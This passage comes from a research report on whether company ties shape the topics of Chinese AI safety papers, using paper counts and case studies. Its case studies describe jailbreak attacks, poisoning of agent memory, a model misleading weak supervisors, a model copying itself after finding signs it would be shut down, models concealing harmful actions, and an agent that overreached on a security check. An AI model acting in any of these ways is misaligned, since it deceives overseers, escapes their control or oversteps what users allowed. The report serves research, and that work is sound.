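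Defenders of the claim can also reply that Chinese companies face other incentives. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI are unusual because reducing large-scale risks from AI was an important motive for founding each of them, as Delaney and colleagues note. Tencent grew out of messaging and games, Alibaba out of online shopping, and both must meet Chinese content rules. Their managers may see no reason to pay for research on deception.

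The best support for this reply is that interpretability research is spread unevenly among the three American companies. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's large share may come more from its values and history than from ordinary business motives. If a company's history matters that much, one cannot expect Alibaba to behave like Anthropic.

Microsoft or Meta would be a better comparison for Alibaba or Tencent, because both were large businesses long before the current AI boom, but data on them are limited. Google DeepMind wrote about 63 percent of the generative AI papers that Strauss and colleagues credited to companies, so the company averages mostly reflect one firm. Meta accounts for about 4 percent, partly because the researchers did not collect papers from its website.

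Ordinary business motives don't all favour guardrails either. Delaney and colleagues considered how each kind of research affects a company's reputation, its legal burdens and the usefulness of its products. Research on human feedback has a strong business case because it makes chatbots more helpful. Interpretability can attract skilled staff and reveal how to build better models. Chinese developers could gain from both kinds of research. The business case is much weaker for building a model that deceives people, even a small one for study, because the results could alarm the public and make the company easier to sue.

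By this reasoning, a profit-minded company anywhere would support some long-term topics and avoid others. Within research on oversight, the paper predicts that companies will prefer methods that produce useful results quickly over speculative ones such as debate. If Chinese companies think the same way, counting all long-term work together could hide their influence. A tie might lead a group to do more work on human feedback and less on deception without changing its total amount of long-term work.

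The reply also narrows the claim from industry ties in general to ties with companies that have particular motives. If those motives come mainly from Chinese law, the companies may only be passing on pressure that universities would face anyway.

### What carries over to China

Research in medicine has found that companies mostly fund work close to their products. This should also be true in China, and the topic lists of Tencent and Ant fit the pattern well. The finding that medical sponsors draw attention away from research that threatens them applies less well, because Chinese developers are more likely to ignore long-term safety than to fight it. Indifference does less harm, since a professor whose company partner doesn't care about interpretability can still study it with other money. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability well suited to universities because researchers can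 improve its methods without the largest models.

For studying China, the patent study's method is more useful than its estimate. The study tracked American biologists and chemists, and most of its data come from before the internet. It also followed careers for up to three decades, far longer than Chinese research on the safety of large language models has existed.

A real effect this small could easily go unnoticed in China. Suppose that 50 percent of the safety papers from Chinese groups without company ties are about guardrails, and that a tie raises this by the same 8.8 percent, to about 54 percent. (The comparison is loose, because the title-word score is not a share of papers.) To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, a study would need roughly 2,000 papers with company ties and as many without, and more if many came from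 the same groups. Yamauchi and Katsurai found fewer joint papers than that on all AI subjects combined. A very large gap between linked and unlinked papers, however, would be hard to explain by company influence alone.

The best-known Chinese universities also work closely with companies, so their research profiles may be narrow like those of elite American universities. But the long-term research also happens at some of these universities. Peking University, for example, works with Tencent and has groups that study oversight and interpretability. Comparing whole universities would miss such differences, so any study of China should look at individual research groups.

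Western companies may also influence Chinese academics who have no ties to them. In Strauss and colleagues' data, company papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. If Chinese researchers follow the same papers, American companies could be drawing them toward interpretability while Chinese companies ask for filters. That might help explain why recent Chinese work on long-term topics resembles Western work so closely.

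A researcher could check whether the motives of particular companies matter by comparing the safety papers that Chinese academics wrote with Microsoft's Beijing laboratory and with Alibaba, which have published with academics about equally often. If the Microsoft papers included much more long-term work, that would suggest that the choice of company matters, although Microsoft may also attract different professors. If the topics were similar, the cause would more likely be something the academics have in common, such as Chinese regulation or their own interests.

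## Counts of Chinese safety papers by topic and affiliation

The best candidate for comparing what research groups have published is Concordia AI's database of Chinese safety papers. It covers April 2023 onward and held more than 700 papers by November 2025, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Concordia set it up to track Chinese work on the dangers of the most advanced AI, so its totals are more useful for measuring growth than the influence of companies.

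### How Concordia selects and sorts papers

*The State of AI Safety in China* gives Concordia's criteria for counting papers as of May 2024. A paper or preprint qualified if Chinese authors had contributed substantially to it and it studied a frontier model. Concordia defined frontier models as general-purpose models roughly as capable as GPT-3.5 or better, and specialised models that could do serious damage, such as those for bioengineering. This definition excluded GPT-3 as too weak and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as not dangerous enough. Concordia also excluded autonomous weapons.

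Each paper then went into one of six categories, which Concordia adapted from the work of Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in the United States. The right-hand column of the table compares these categories with guardrail and long-term work, a distinction Concordia does not use.

| Concordia's category | What it covers | Closest to |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Controlling how AI systems tend to behave and making their actions benefit society | Both |
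| Robustness | Withstanding outside interference, including jailbreaks | Mostly guardrails |
| Systemic safety | Cyberattacks, scientific misuse, deepfake detection, watermarks | Neither |
| Monitoring (evaluations) | Detecting hazardous new capabilities | Both |
| Monitoring (interpretability) | Explaining what happens inside a model | Long-term work |
| Monitoring (other) | Hidden triggers, how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy | Neither |

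Concordia AI found that Chinese safety papers in 2024 were still concentrated on alignment and robustness. Robustness research is largely about attacks and defences, which fits the claim that Chinese research leans toward guardrails. But we can't tell from these categories whether it does, because alignment mixes the two kinds of work and deception has no category of its own.

Interpretability is easier to track because it has its own category. In spring 2024 it lagged well behind the other research directions. It was still a small part of the total for 2024 as a whole, but the number and share of interpretability papers both grew. Several groups were looking for the neurons or other components that make a model behave safely.

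Concordia also keeps a list of "key research groups". A group qualifies if at least one member has been an anchor author, meaning one of the last two or three authors listed, on three or more papers. In May 2024, 11 groups qualified, two fewer than in October 2023. The number fell because Concordia had tightened its rule, not because interest had declined. It removed five groups that had published too little, merged two at Tsinghua and added four.

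This rule works well for finding the people who direct research but poorly for finding company ties. If a Tsinghua professor anchors three papers, each with two ByteDance employees in the middle of the author list, Tsinghua gains a key group, but ByteDance doesn't appear on the list of key groups.

### How fast the field has grown

The published figures show a steep rise, though they mix averages with single months.

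| Period | Papers a month | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly April to October 2023 | 6 | Average |
| The following six months | Nearly 15 | Average |
| 2024 | 18 | Average |
| June 2025 | About 36 | Single month |
| April 2026 | 57 | Single month |

The last two figures come from Concordia's July 2026 report, as summarised in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The June 2025 figure looks typical, although a single month can be unusual, for example if many authors post papers just after a conference deadline. The database would have held roughly 280 papers by the end of 2024, at about 7 a month in 2023 and 18 a month in 2024. To pass 700 by November 2025, it must have gained about 38 a month, unless Concordia loosened its rules or added older papers. There is no similar check on the April 2026 figure.

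Part of the claim is that industry ties reduce the amount of long-term safety work China produces. Chinese researchers published more interpretability papers in 2024, so at least that kind of long-term work was not shrinking. Industry ties could still have slowed its growth, but we can't tell from the totals how many papers Chinese researchers would have written without them.

Company laboratories led only two of the 11 key groups in May 2024 and five of the 24 in December 2024. Universities accounted for most of the increase in the total. According to EconoTimes, the list had 28 groups by July 2026, 20 of them at universities. The other eight were at companies, state-backed laboratories or other institutions.

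The increase from 11 groups to 24 may exaggerate the change. Concordia AI suggests that more researchers were making frontier safety their main focus, since the number of groups doubled while monthly output held steady. But the database also covered a longer period by December. If the three papers needed for listing could come from any part of that period, a professor who anchored one paper every six months would have missed the list in May and made it by December without publishing more often.

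EconoTimes also reports that Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored roughly one in ten papers, so a count of company ties depends noticeably on how the lab is classified. The article gives neither topic shares nor the number of papers with company authors. Concordia AI released the full report on 14 July 2026 with an interactive website, which would be the natural place to start compiling those figures.

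Data on all AI research suggest another reason Chinese safety papers might cluster around certain topics. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* ("60 percent of AI papers involve several institutions, 29.9 percent international collaboration", 2026) reports on an index of AI research for the first quarter of 2026. In the index, research in mainland China was the most concentrated on popular topics, while American research covered a wider range. Universities and public institutes do most of the Chinese work, although leading companies and new kinds of laboratory have considerable influence. In the United States, company research is spread more widely through the field.

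If Chinese researchers tend to choose popular subjects across AI, many would probably study jailbreaks once jailbreaks became popular, with or without a company partner. The same tendency could produce many papers on deception. The index doesn't separate safety research from other AI research, so it can't show which of these has happened.

### What the selection rules leave out

Two of Concordia's rules affect the balance between guardrails and long-term work, and they push it in opposite directions.

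The database excludes papers on small models, which interpretability researchers often study because they take less compute to run and are easier to analyze. *The State of AI Safety in China* acknowledges that this exclusion is part of the reason interpretability makes up so little of the database. The low share does not mean that Chinese academics neglect the subject.

The focus on frontier risks probably excludes much of the work on content safety. A test of whether a chatbot insults people or repeats banned political claims doesn't detect a hazardous new capability, and it doesn't clearly fit any of the other five categories. The 2024 survey still includes some of this work, such as FLAMES, a benchmark from Shanghai AI Laboratory that tests for ordinary harmlessness and for Chinese values like harmony.

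The missing content-safety work could be substantial. In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, compared Chinese and foreign safety benchmarks. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT found that foreign tests emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. A database of frontier research will miss many of these compliance tests.

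How the missing papers affect the claim about industry ties depends on who wrote them. In the invented example below, the frontier papers show no difference between groups with and without a company author. The second row adds 50 content-safety papers, 30 of them industry-linked. The third row includes those and adds 40 interpretability papers on small models, only 4 of them industry-linked.

| Papers counted (invented data) | Guardrail share of industry-linked papers | Guardrail share of other papers |
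|---|---|---|
| Frontier papers only | 10 of 20 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Plus content safety | 40 of 50 (80%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Plus interpretability of small models | 40 of 54 (74%) | 60 of 136 (44%) |

The gap grows from zero to 30 percentage points, although no researcher has changed topics. The example assumes that companies mostly join content-safety projects and leave small-model interpretability to universities. That seems plausible, since companies need content filters and a university laboratory can afford to study small models, but there are no figures to confirm it. If the assumption is correct, the pattern that the claim predicts would not appear in the frontier database.

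### A count of 48 papers from Concordia's newsletters

Concordia's newsletters describe recent Chinese papers and usually name the authors' institutions. This report's count covers the 48 technical papers featured in six issues between early 2025 and spring 2026, and it uses only the institutions and descriptions in the newsletters. For 24 of the papers, the newsletters give only a title, so some topic codes are educated guesses.

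A paper's industry tie counts as unclear if its list of institutions is missing or obviously incomplete, or if it is hard to tell whether a listed institution is a company. One example, from Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* (2025), is a paper by Nankai University and the China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology, because it is unclear from the academy's name whether it is a commercial body. In this first pass, Shanghai AI Laboratory does not count as a company.

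Each paper's topic code reflects the failure it addresses. The guardrail category also includes attacks on a model's safety training and everyday mistakes by AI agents. ReasoningShield, a Fudan University paper covered in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025), is a typical guardrail paper and presents a content-safety detector. Interpretability counts as long-term work if pursued for its own sake.

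"Both" is for papers that apply interpretability to a present-day problem. For example, researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University found parts of a model that respond to unsafe prompts and used them to build a filter (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). "Neither" is for papers on cultural values, the misuse of AI in science or cyberattacks, and methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge.

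| Topic | Industry-linked | No company named | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term guardrails | 1 | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| Long-term safety | 3 | 6 | 5 | 14 |
| Both | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Neither, or title too vague | 3 | 9 | 0 | 12 |
| All papers | 9 | 26 | 13 | 48 |

Only nine papers name a company, too few for percentages to mean much. This section lists them so that readers can check the coding.

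| Company | Partners named | Subject | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaohongshu | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Supervising superhuman AI through critiques of critiques | Long-term |
| Alibaba | None | Debate between models as an aid to supervision | Long-term |
| China Mobile | Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications | Agents that break rules to finish a task | Long-term |
| Microsoft | City University of Hong Kong, Harbin Institute of Technology | Internal signals behind a model's refusals | Both |
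| Alibaba | Renmin and Zhejiang universities | Interpreting a model's safety-related features | Both |
| 01.AI | Tsinghua University, Nanyang Technological University | Automated attacks on search agents | Guardrails |
| Ant Group | Renmin University | Adapting a model to individual users' preferences | Neither |
| ByteDance | Shanghai AI Laboratory and others | Safety tests for scientific uses | Neither |
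| Tencent | Tsinghua University and others | Safety risks that arise during training | Too vague |

The industry-linked papers do not lean toward guardrails. Three are about long-term safety and one is about guardrails, compared with six of each among the papers with no company named. If every paper coded "both" is counted as guardrail work, the industry-linked group has three guardrail papers and three long-term papers, and the other group has eleven and six. The Alibaba paper on debate should arguably be excluded because it has no university author and so isn't evidence about academics. Excluding it from this second count leaves three industry-linked guardrail papers and two long-term ones, close to the balance in the other group.

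Several codes are debatable. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025) features a paper from Beijing Foreign Studies University on the neurons associated with "core socialist values". The paper could be interpretability research for its own sake or a step toward meeting Chinese content rules, so it is coded as "both". Tests of chemical and biological misuse are coded as "neither", but someone who counts every safety benchmark as a guardrail would move the ByteDance paper to guardrails.

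Shanghai AI Laboratory took part in nine of the 48 papers, including the ByteDance paper. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, by the American think tank IAPS, lists supporting the Chinese AI industry among the laboratory's primary aims, so it is reasonable to test the effect of counting the laboratory as a company. Doing so raises the number of industry-linked papers from 9 to 17, with six on long-term safety and three on guardrails. The remaining 31 papers include eight on long-term safety and nine on guardrails. Counting the laboratory as a company therefore doesn't reveal an industry tilt toward guardrails in this sample.

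The 13 papers with unclear affiliations are a bigger problem. They include five on guardrails and five on long-term safety. If all five guardrail papers had an unnamed company author and none of the long-term papers did, the industry-linked papers would include six on guardrails and three on long-term safety, while the papers without a company author would include six and eleven. This assumption is extreme, but a few missing affiliations could reverse the result. The newsletter gives no institution for one of the five guardrail papers, which describes an attack on coding agents called SkillJect.

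Chance could also hide a large tilt toward guardrails, because the sample has only six industry-linked papers that fall on one side or the other, even with the "both" papers counted as guardrails. If three-quarters of all industry-linked papers in China were about guardrails, a random draw of six would still contain three or fewer guardrail papers about one time in six.

### How the editors' choices affect the count

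Concordia's editors choose papers for the newsletters that they find noteworthy for frontier safety, so the sample is not random. In one issue, they describe the selection as "just a subset" of the interesting papers published. A paper on a routine content filter built with Tencent is unlikely to appear, however many such papers exist. The count can therefore show that industry-linked papers on long-term topics exist, but not how common they are.

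The editors also group papers by theme. In Issue 19, the only two papers under the heading for scalable oversight were the Xiaohongshu and Alibaba papers. These are two of the three industry-linked long-term papers in the sample, so the table might have had only one if the editors had chosen another theme that month. Still, both papers they found on scalable oversight had company authors.

Issue 21 featured deception, and none of its ten papers named a company. That is too few papers to show that companies avoid research on deceptive models. Seven papers in the whole sample deal with deception or concealment, and one of them, the China Mobile paper, names a company. This is about what the overall rate of nine in 48 would predict.

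Current events also affect which papers the newsletter selects. Early in 2026 a popular AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly in China, and several government agencies issued warnings about it. The spring newsletter therefore concentrated on agent safety, including a monitoring system from Shanghai AI Laboratory and a method from Tianjin University for containing an agent's mistakes. Both count as guardrails here. A count from spring 2025 alone would have had a different balance, even if relations between companies and universities were the same.

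The count also leaves out three works mentioned in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, because the issue has no section on technical papers and gives few details. One is a security framework for OpenClaw by Tsinghua University and Ant Group. Including it would bring the number of industry-linked guardrail papers to two. The other two are from other institutions. The sample also lacks issue 25, which, according to a summary, reported new work on deceptive agents, weaknesses in how models use tools, and automated attacks.

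### What a company name on a paper misses

Affiliations alone are a poor measure of company ties, even in a complete and unbiased list of papers. They miss company grants, which appear instead in acknowledgements like those the Tencent and Ant funds require. They also don't distinguish strong ties from weak ones, since a paper counts as industry-linked whether one of its ten authors is a company employee or nine are. Most AI papers now involve several institutions, so a company may well be a minor partner.

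Some affiliations reflect a career move. A student may finish a project at university, take a job at Alibaba and list the new employer when the paper comes out. The paper then looks industry-linked although Alibaba had no part in choosing the subject. Conversely, a paper that a company did influence can look unlinked if an intern works on the company's problem but lists only the university, or if a professor runs a start-up and leaves it off the paper. Both errors would usually make a real difference between the two groups look smaller, because each group would include papers that belong in the other.

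Counting by anchor author would solve part of this problem. A company probably had a large say in a paper's topic if the anchor author works there, but its influence is less certain if the anchor author is a professor and the only company author is a student in the middle of the list. The newsletters seldom give enough detail to count this way, but the papers' first pages usually do.

State ownership also makes papers harder to classify. China Mobile is a company, so its paper is industry-linked, but the state controls it and its priorities may differ from those of Alibaba or ByteDance. Bodies such as CAICT are not companies, but IAPS judges that CAICT probably has a great deal of influence over the AI industry through its leading role in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. A professor who works with CAICT may therefore be influenced by companies' concerns without ever writing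 a paper with a company. A good count would list private companies, state-owned companies and state-backed laboratories separately.

Paper counts also don't measure effort evenly. A team can test a new jailbreak on existing models in a few weeks, while a study of how deception develops during training may take a year. If a laboratory splits its staff equally between the two, most of its papers will probably be about jailbreaks. Short projects may be especially common under one-year company grants, so if industry-linked papers focus more on guardrails, part of any difference could reflect faster publication. Counting researchers or months of work would measure effort more accurately, but those data are rarely public.

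A list of papers also omits projects that nobody started. If a professor drops a plan to study oversight because a company has offered money for content safety, only the content-safety paper will appear in the list. Interviews or rejected grant proposals might reveal such cases.

Despite these problems, coding the whole Concordia database would be quite informative. If about one paper in five names a company, as in the newsletters, 700 papers would include roughly 130 industry-linked ones. That would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of about 14 percentage points in the guardrail share between industry-linked and other papers, or a somewhat larger gap if many papers come from the same groups. The sample would be too small to detect an effect the size of the one found among American life scientists who patent. Covering the work that Concordia's rules exclude would also require a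 second set of papers, on content safety and small models.

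## Industry-linked and other Chinese safety papers compared

Individual papers can show details that paper counts miss, such as who had the idea and what the company contributed. A single study of scalable oversight that academics wrote with company employees would disprove the claim that industry ties always keep academics away from that subject. But a few hand-picked papers can't show how common such cases are. The table sorts eight such papers by topic and by whether any author lists a company affiliation.

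| | With a company author | With no company named |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term guardrails | Automated tests for harmful answers (Zhejiang University and Alibaba, 2024); security of OpenClaw agents (Tsinghua University and Ant Group, 2026) | A benchmark of 30,000 prompts (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2024); a content-safety detector (Fudan University and the Shanghai Innovation Institute, 2025) |
| Long-term safety | Strong models that mislead weak supervisors (Renmin University and Tencent, 2024); supervision through critiques (Chinese Academy of Sciences and Xiaohongshu, 2025) | Why safety training wears off (Peking University, 2024); AI systems that copy themselves (Fudan University, 2025) |

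### Guardrail work with a company

*S-Eval* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents an automated test of whether chatbots give harmful answers. Seven authors were at Zhejiang University, including the last three listed, and five were at Alibaba.

The researchers first listed 102 risks in eight areas, such as crime, extremism and data privacy. They then trained a language model to write risky requests for each risk and to disguise them with ten known kinds of jailbreak. This produced 20,000 plain requests, half in Chinese and half in English, and 200,000 disguised ones. A second model judged whether the answers were safe. On 2,000 answers that people had also labelled, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe answers) was 92 percent in Chinese and 88 percent in English, compared with 78 and 72 percent for GPT-4-Turbo.

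The researchers tested 21 models on a sample of 2,000 plain requests and 20,000 versions of them disguised with ten jailbreaks. Baidu's ErnieBot 4.0 did best on the plain requests, answering 80 percent safely in Chinese and 88 percent in English. No model held up well against the jailbreaks. When the researchers tried all ten on each request, at least one worked for an average of 99 percent of requests in Chinese and 96 percent in English.

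According to the paper, an unnamed industrial partner, presumably Alibaba, was already using S-Eval to test models that serve millions of people. This is the kind of commercially useful joint project that the claim predicts. But the paper also reports that for 99.8 percent of the Chinese requests, at least one jailbreak worked on Alibaba's own Qwen-72B-Chat. A company determined to suppress embarrassing findings would have blocked that figure, although most competitors' models did about as badly.

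Alibaba's involvement could also have influenced the ranking. The models that write the requests and judge the answers are both modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and the accuracy test used only answers from another Qwen model. But among the freely downloadable models, Qwen-72B-Chat came first only in Chinese. In English it came fifth, behind two models from Meta, one from Baichuan and a smaller Qwen. The judge's scores for 12 models also agreed closely with those of a similar tool from Meta.

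The newer example, *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), comes from Tsinghua and Ant Group. It analyses the security of OpenClaw, an AI agent that takes instructions through messaging apps and can run commands on its user's computer. Deng lists both affiliations, ten of the other authors list only Tsinghua, and seven list only Ant.

The researchers divided the agent's work into five stages: starting up, taking in information, reasoning, choosing an action and carrying it out. They demonstrated a failure at each stage. In one case, a false rule planted in the agent's long-term memory made it refuse harmless requests in later sessions. They then matched 15 threats with layers of defence, such as vetting add-ons before installation and restricting what the agent can do on the computer. This is a proposed design, and the paper gives no figures for how many attacks it would stop.

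In one failure, which involved no attacker, a user asked for a simple security check and the agent changed firewall settings and restarted services until nobody could reach the system, although each step looked reasonable on its own. This is a small, everyday version of losing control of an AI system. Deng and colleagues suggest having a second model check the agent's plans against the user's request and having people approve irreversible actions. Both measures would also help people supervise a much more capable system.

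It isn't clear that Ant changed what the Tsinghua researchers studied. The reference list includes a February 2026 paper on hijacking agents, written a month earlier by Deng, the corresponding author Qi Li and four others. Ant therefore seems more likely to have selected researchers already working on agent security than to have steered them toward it, unless it was also involved in the earlier paper.

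Other researchers also worked on OpenClaw, with no company named. Concordia AI mentions a security audit tool from the Beijing AI Safety Institute and a vulnerability that researchers from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University disclosed and patched. All of this work appeared during a surge of official and public concern about the agent, and that concern may be enough to explain why researchers chose it.

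### Guardrail work without a company

Shanghai AI Laboratory has produced at least two safety benchmarks, according to *The State of AI Safety in China*. One, SALAD-Bench, includes more than 200 questions on dangers such as cyberattacks, psychological manipulation and biological and chemical harm. Yuan and colleagues count 30,000 prompts in total, some disguised as jailbreaks. The other, FLAMES, has 2,251 Chinese prompts, all designed by hand.

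S-Eval is much larger than either, mainly because a model wrote it. Nearly every model also scored lower on S-Eval than on FLAMES, which Yuan and colleagues took as a sign that S-Eval exposes risks better. But S-Eval is harder partly because they discarded requests that a set of trial models answered too safely. The company tie therefore doesn't seem to have produced a different kind of benchmark, though it did give S-Eval an immediate user.

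Shanghai AI Laboratory develops models itself and has some of the same needs as a company, so universities offer clearer examples. Fudan's ReasoningShield, which Concordia AI lists among the papers of May 2025, looks for harmful content in the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Concordia AI reports that the filter from Xi'an Jiaotong University cut the success rate of attacks from 80 percent to under 5 percent. Another paper from early 2025, mainly by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a defence against jailbreaks that unfold over several messages. The defence trains the model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless requests clearly apart, so that it can refuse harmful requests without refusing too many harmless ones.

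These projects are very similar in purpose to the work with Alibaba and Ant. Chinese academics also choose guardrail topics without a company co-author, so a joint paper on guardrails is weak evidence that the company chose the topic.

### Long-term work with a company

Researchers at Renmin University and Tencent's WeChat have studied what could go wrong when AI systems know more than their supervisors. Their work builds on an OpenAI experiment, which *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) explains. OpenAI used a weak model, roughly at the level of GPT-2, as a stand-in for a human supervisor and trained GPT-4 on its labels. It then measured how much of the gap GPT-4 closed between the weak model's score and that of a strong model trained on correct labels. If those scores were 60 and 80 percent, for example, a score of 75 percent would close three-quarters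 of the gap. OpenAI found that the strong model could outperform its weak supervisor, which offers some hope that people could supervise systems more capable than themselves.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, asked whether this success hides a problem. A student might behave well on the questions its teacher understands and badly on the others, where the teacher wouldn't notice. Five of the eight authors were at Renmin, including the last two, and three were at WeChat. Their main experiment had four steps:

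1. They trained a weak model on 4,000 human judgements about which of two answers is less harmful.
2. The weak model labelled another 4,000 pairs, and a strong model learned from its labels.
3. A second copy of the strong model learned from the same labels but also had a conflicting goal, such as being more helpful.
4. On up to 4,000 test pairs, the researchers picked out those that the first copy got right and the second got wrong.

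The deception score is the share of these new mistakes that fall in the teacher's blind spot, where the strong model is confident of the right answer and the weak model isn't. The researchers set the confidence threshold at 75 percent. If the conflicting goal causes 100 new mistakes and 30 are in the blind spot, the score is 0.3.

In the first set of tests, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some passed 0.5. They rose as the gap between teacher and student widened. The scores fell somewhat when the weak model trained an intermediate model that then trained the strong one, but not when the training used only the teacher's correct and confident labels.

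"Deception" is a strong word, because the score measures where mistakes fall, not whether the model intends to mislead. A model that made its new mistakes at random would still score above zero, since some test cases lie in the blind spot. A stronger student also makes the blind spot larger, because it is confident about more cases. Yang and colleagues checked for this and found that the scores rose faster than the blind spot grew, so chance doesn't seem to explain the whole increase.

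Nothing in the paper shows what WeChat wanted from the project. The second example has clearer evidence of who chose the subject. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can supervise an AI system by judging criticism of its answers instead of the answers themselves. Four authors were at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The other four, including the last two listed, were at Xiaohongshu, the company behind the social media app known in English as RedNote.

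According to a note on the first page, the main idea came from a conversation between two of the Xiaohongshu authors, and two of the academy's researchers did the work as interns at the company. The company seems to have drawn young academics into long-term safety work, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the claim were true. The group may have reached the subject through more practical work, since six of them also wrote a 2024 paper on how to evaluate reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training.

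In the first experiment, 32 people with bachelor's degrees worked on exam questions. Some answered directly. Others criticised two people's answers and gave their own verdict, and others did the same with two of those critiques. On maths questions from China's university entrance exam, accuracy rose from 66 percent for direct answers to 83 percent for critiques, 91 percent for critiques of critiques and 94 percent with one more level of critique.

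Part of that improvement comes from combining several people's work. A critique of critiques draws on two answers and two critiques, so it takes about five times the effort of a single answer. Wen and colleagues therefore compared it with majority votes that took the same total effort. On the maths questions, critiques of critiques reached 91 percent, compared with 87 percent for a vote among critiques and 82 percent for a vote among direct answers. Across five kinds of question, the advantage over the best vote ranged from zero to 4 percentage points, and 4 points is fewer than three questions out of 64.

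In a second experiment, people reviewed the work of Alibaba's Qwen models on questions that most of the reviewers found too hard. On difficult maths questions with the larger model, people alone got 44 percent right and the model got 63 percent. People who criticised the model's answers reached 69 percent, and those who judged its critiques reached 70 percent. Adding a further level of critique lowered accuracy to 66 percent. When the models judged their own critiques without people, they seldom improved on their first answers. The method is promising but far from proven. For the claim about industry ties, these results matter less than the fact that a company started a project on scalable oversight.

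A paper by Microsoft and two universities on the signals behind a model's refusals is harder to classify because it is relevant to both interpretability and jailbreaks. According to Concordia AI, the researchers found one main signal and several smaller ones related to tone and role-play. They also showed that someone could use this knowledge to get around a model's safety training.

The Tencent and Xiaohongshu papers cover subjects that are also commercially useful. Companies pay people to judge chatbot answers, and cheaper or more reliable judgements would improve their products. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour this kind of oversight research. Alibaba's own paper on debate also fits that expectation, since it uses arguments between two strong models to make a weaker model a better supervisor.

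### Long-term work without a company

A little extra training can undo a model's safety training, even if the new examples are harmless. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) investigates why. All ten authors were at Peking University.

Ji and colleagues base their explanation on the amount of data used at each stage of training. A language model first learns from a large body of text and later from a much smaller set of examples of good behaviour. They treat training as a form of data compression, because a model that predicts text well can also compress it well. Under their assumptions, training on a small amount of new data worsens the model's fit to each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the original text is 1,000 times larger than the set of good examples, the fit to the good examples worsens about 1,000 times as fast. The effects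 of safety training therefore disappear first, and the model returns to the patterns of its original text.

To test this, the researchers saved three copies of a model at successive points in its later training. They compared how easily a later copy learned to imitate an earlier one, and the reverse. Training error was lower when the later copy imitated the earlier one in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. This isn't conclusive, because the earlier copies' answers may have been easier to predict.

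In another experiment, models trained on more safe examples lost their good behaviour faster when the researchers then trained them on unsafe ones. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those trained on more text. The paper counts as long-term work because it tests whether alignment can last. It also matters for guardrails, since anyone who could reliably reverse alignment could jailbreak downloadable models cheaply.

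Fudan's research on self-copying systems fits the long-term category better. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) reported self-replication with two models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. Pan, Dai and colleagues extended the test to 32 models in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). All six authors were at Fudan.

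The researchers gave each model standard tools for running commands and told it to set up a copy of itself on another machine it could access. An attempt counted only if the copy ran separately and responded to messages. Each system had ten attempts, and 11 of the 32 succeeded at least once. Larger models did better, with the success rate rising from 10 percent for a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 70 percent for one with 123 billion.

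OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on parts of this task and concluded that the risk was low. The Fudan results challenge that conclusion, but the researchers told the systems to copy themselves and gave them the access to do it, so the main test doesn't show that a system would copy itself unprompted or could get past real security. In at least one run of a further test, a system working on an unrelated task found signs that people intended to shut it down and copied itself without being told to.

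*Nuclear Deployed*, a March 2025 paper from Tsinghua University and the state-backed Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, has similarly alarming findings. According to Concordia AI, the researchers ran 14,400 simulations with 12 leading models in high-stakes situations such as wars and pandemics. Many of the models chose harmful actions and then tried to conceal them. Models that were better at reasoning were more prone to deception.

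The industry-linked papers may differ from the others in subject. The Tencent and Xiaohongshu papers are about training and supervising models, which companies have to do anyway. The Fudan and Tsinghua papers report frightening behaviour in models that are already available, and a company might not want to be associated with such findings. This difference would fit the shift between long-term topics that Delaney and colleagues' reasoning suggests, but a handful of papers can't establish it, and some don't fit. Yang and colleagues, three of whom were Tencent employees, reported worrying results, and the China Mobile paper in Concordia's newsletters is about agents that break rules.

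### The same group with and without a company

*The State of AI Safety in China* describes two papers from TSAIL, a machine-learning group at Tsinghua. In one, the group worked with the AI security company RealAI to study how well the chatbots Bard and GPT-4V withstand manipulated images. In the other, the group developed a way to jailbreak systems made up of several AI agents. The survey names no partner for this second paper.

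Both papers are about attacks on existing models, so the company made no visible difference to the kind of topic. That could reflect selection or a long relationship that influenced both papers, and two papers are too few to test the company's influence.

In Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University, guardrail work has contributed to long-term work. For their experiments on safety training, Ji and colleagues used the group's earlier BeaverTails, a collection of safe and unsafe answers, and its earlier model for scoring how safe an answer is. Both are typical tools for building guardrails. BeaverTails thus helped the group study a long-term question, although in a simple count it would appear as effort taken away from such questions.

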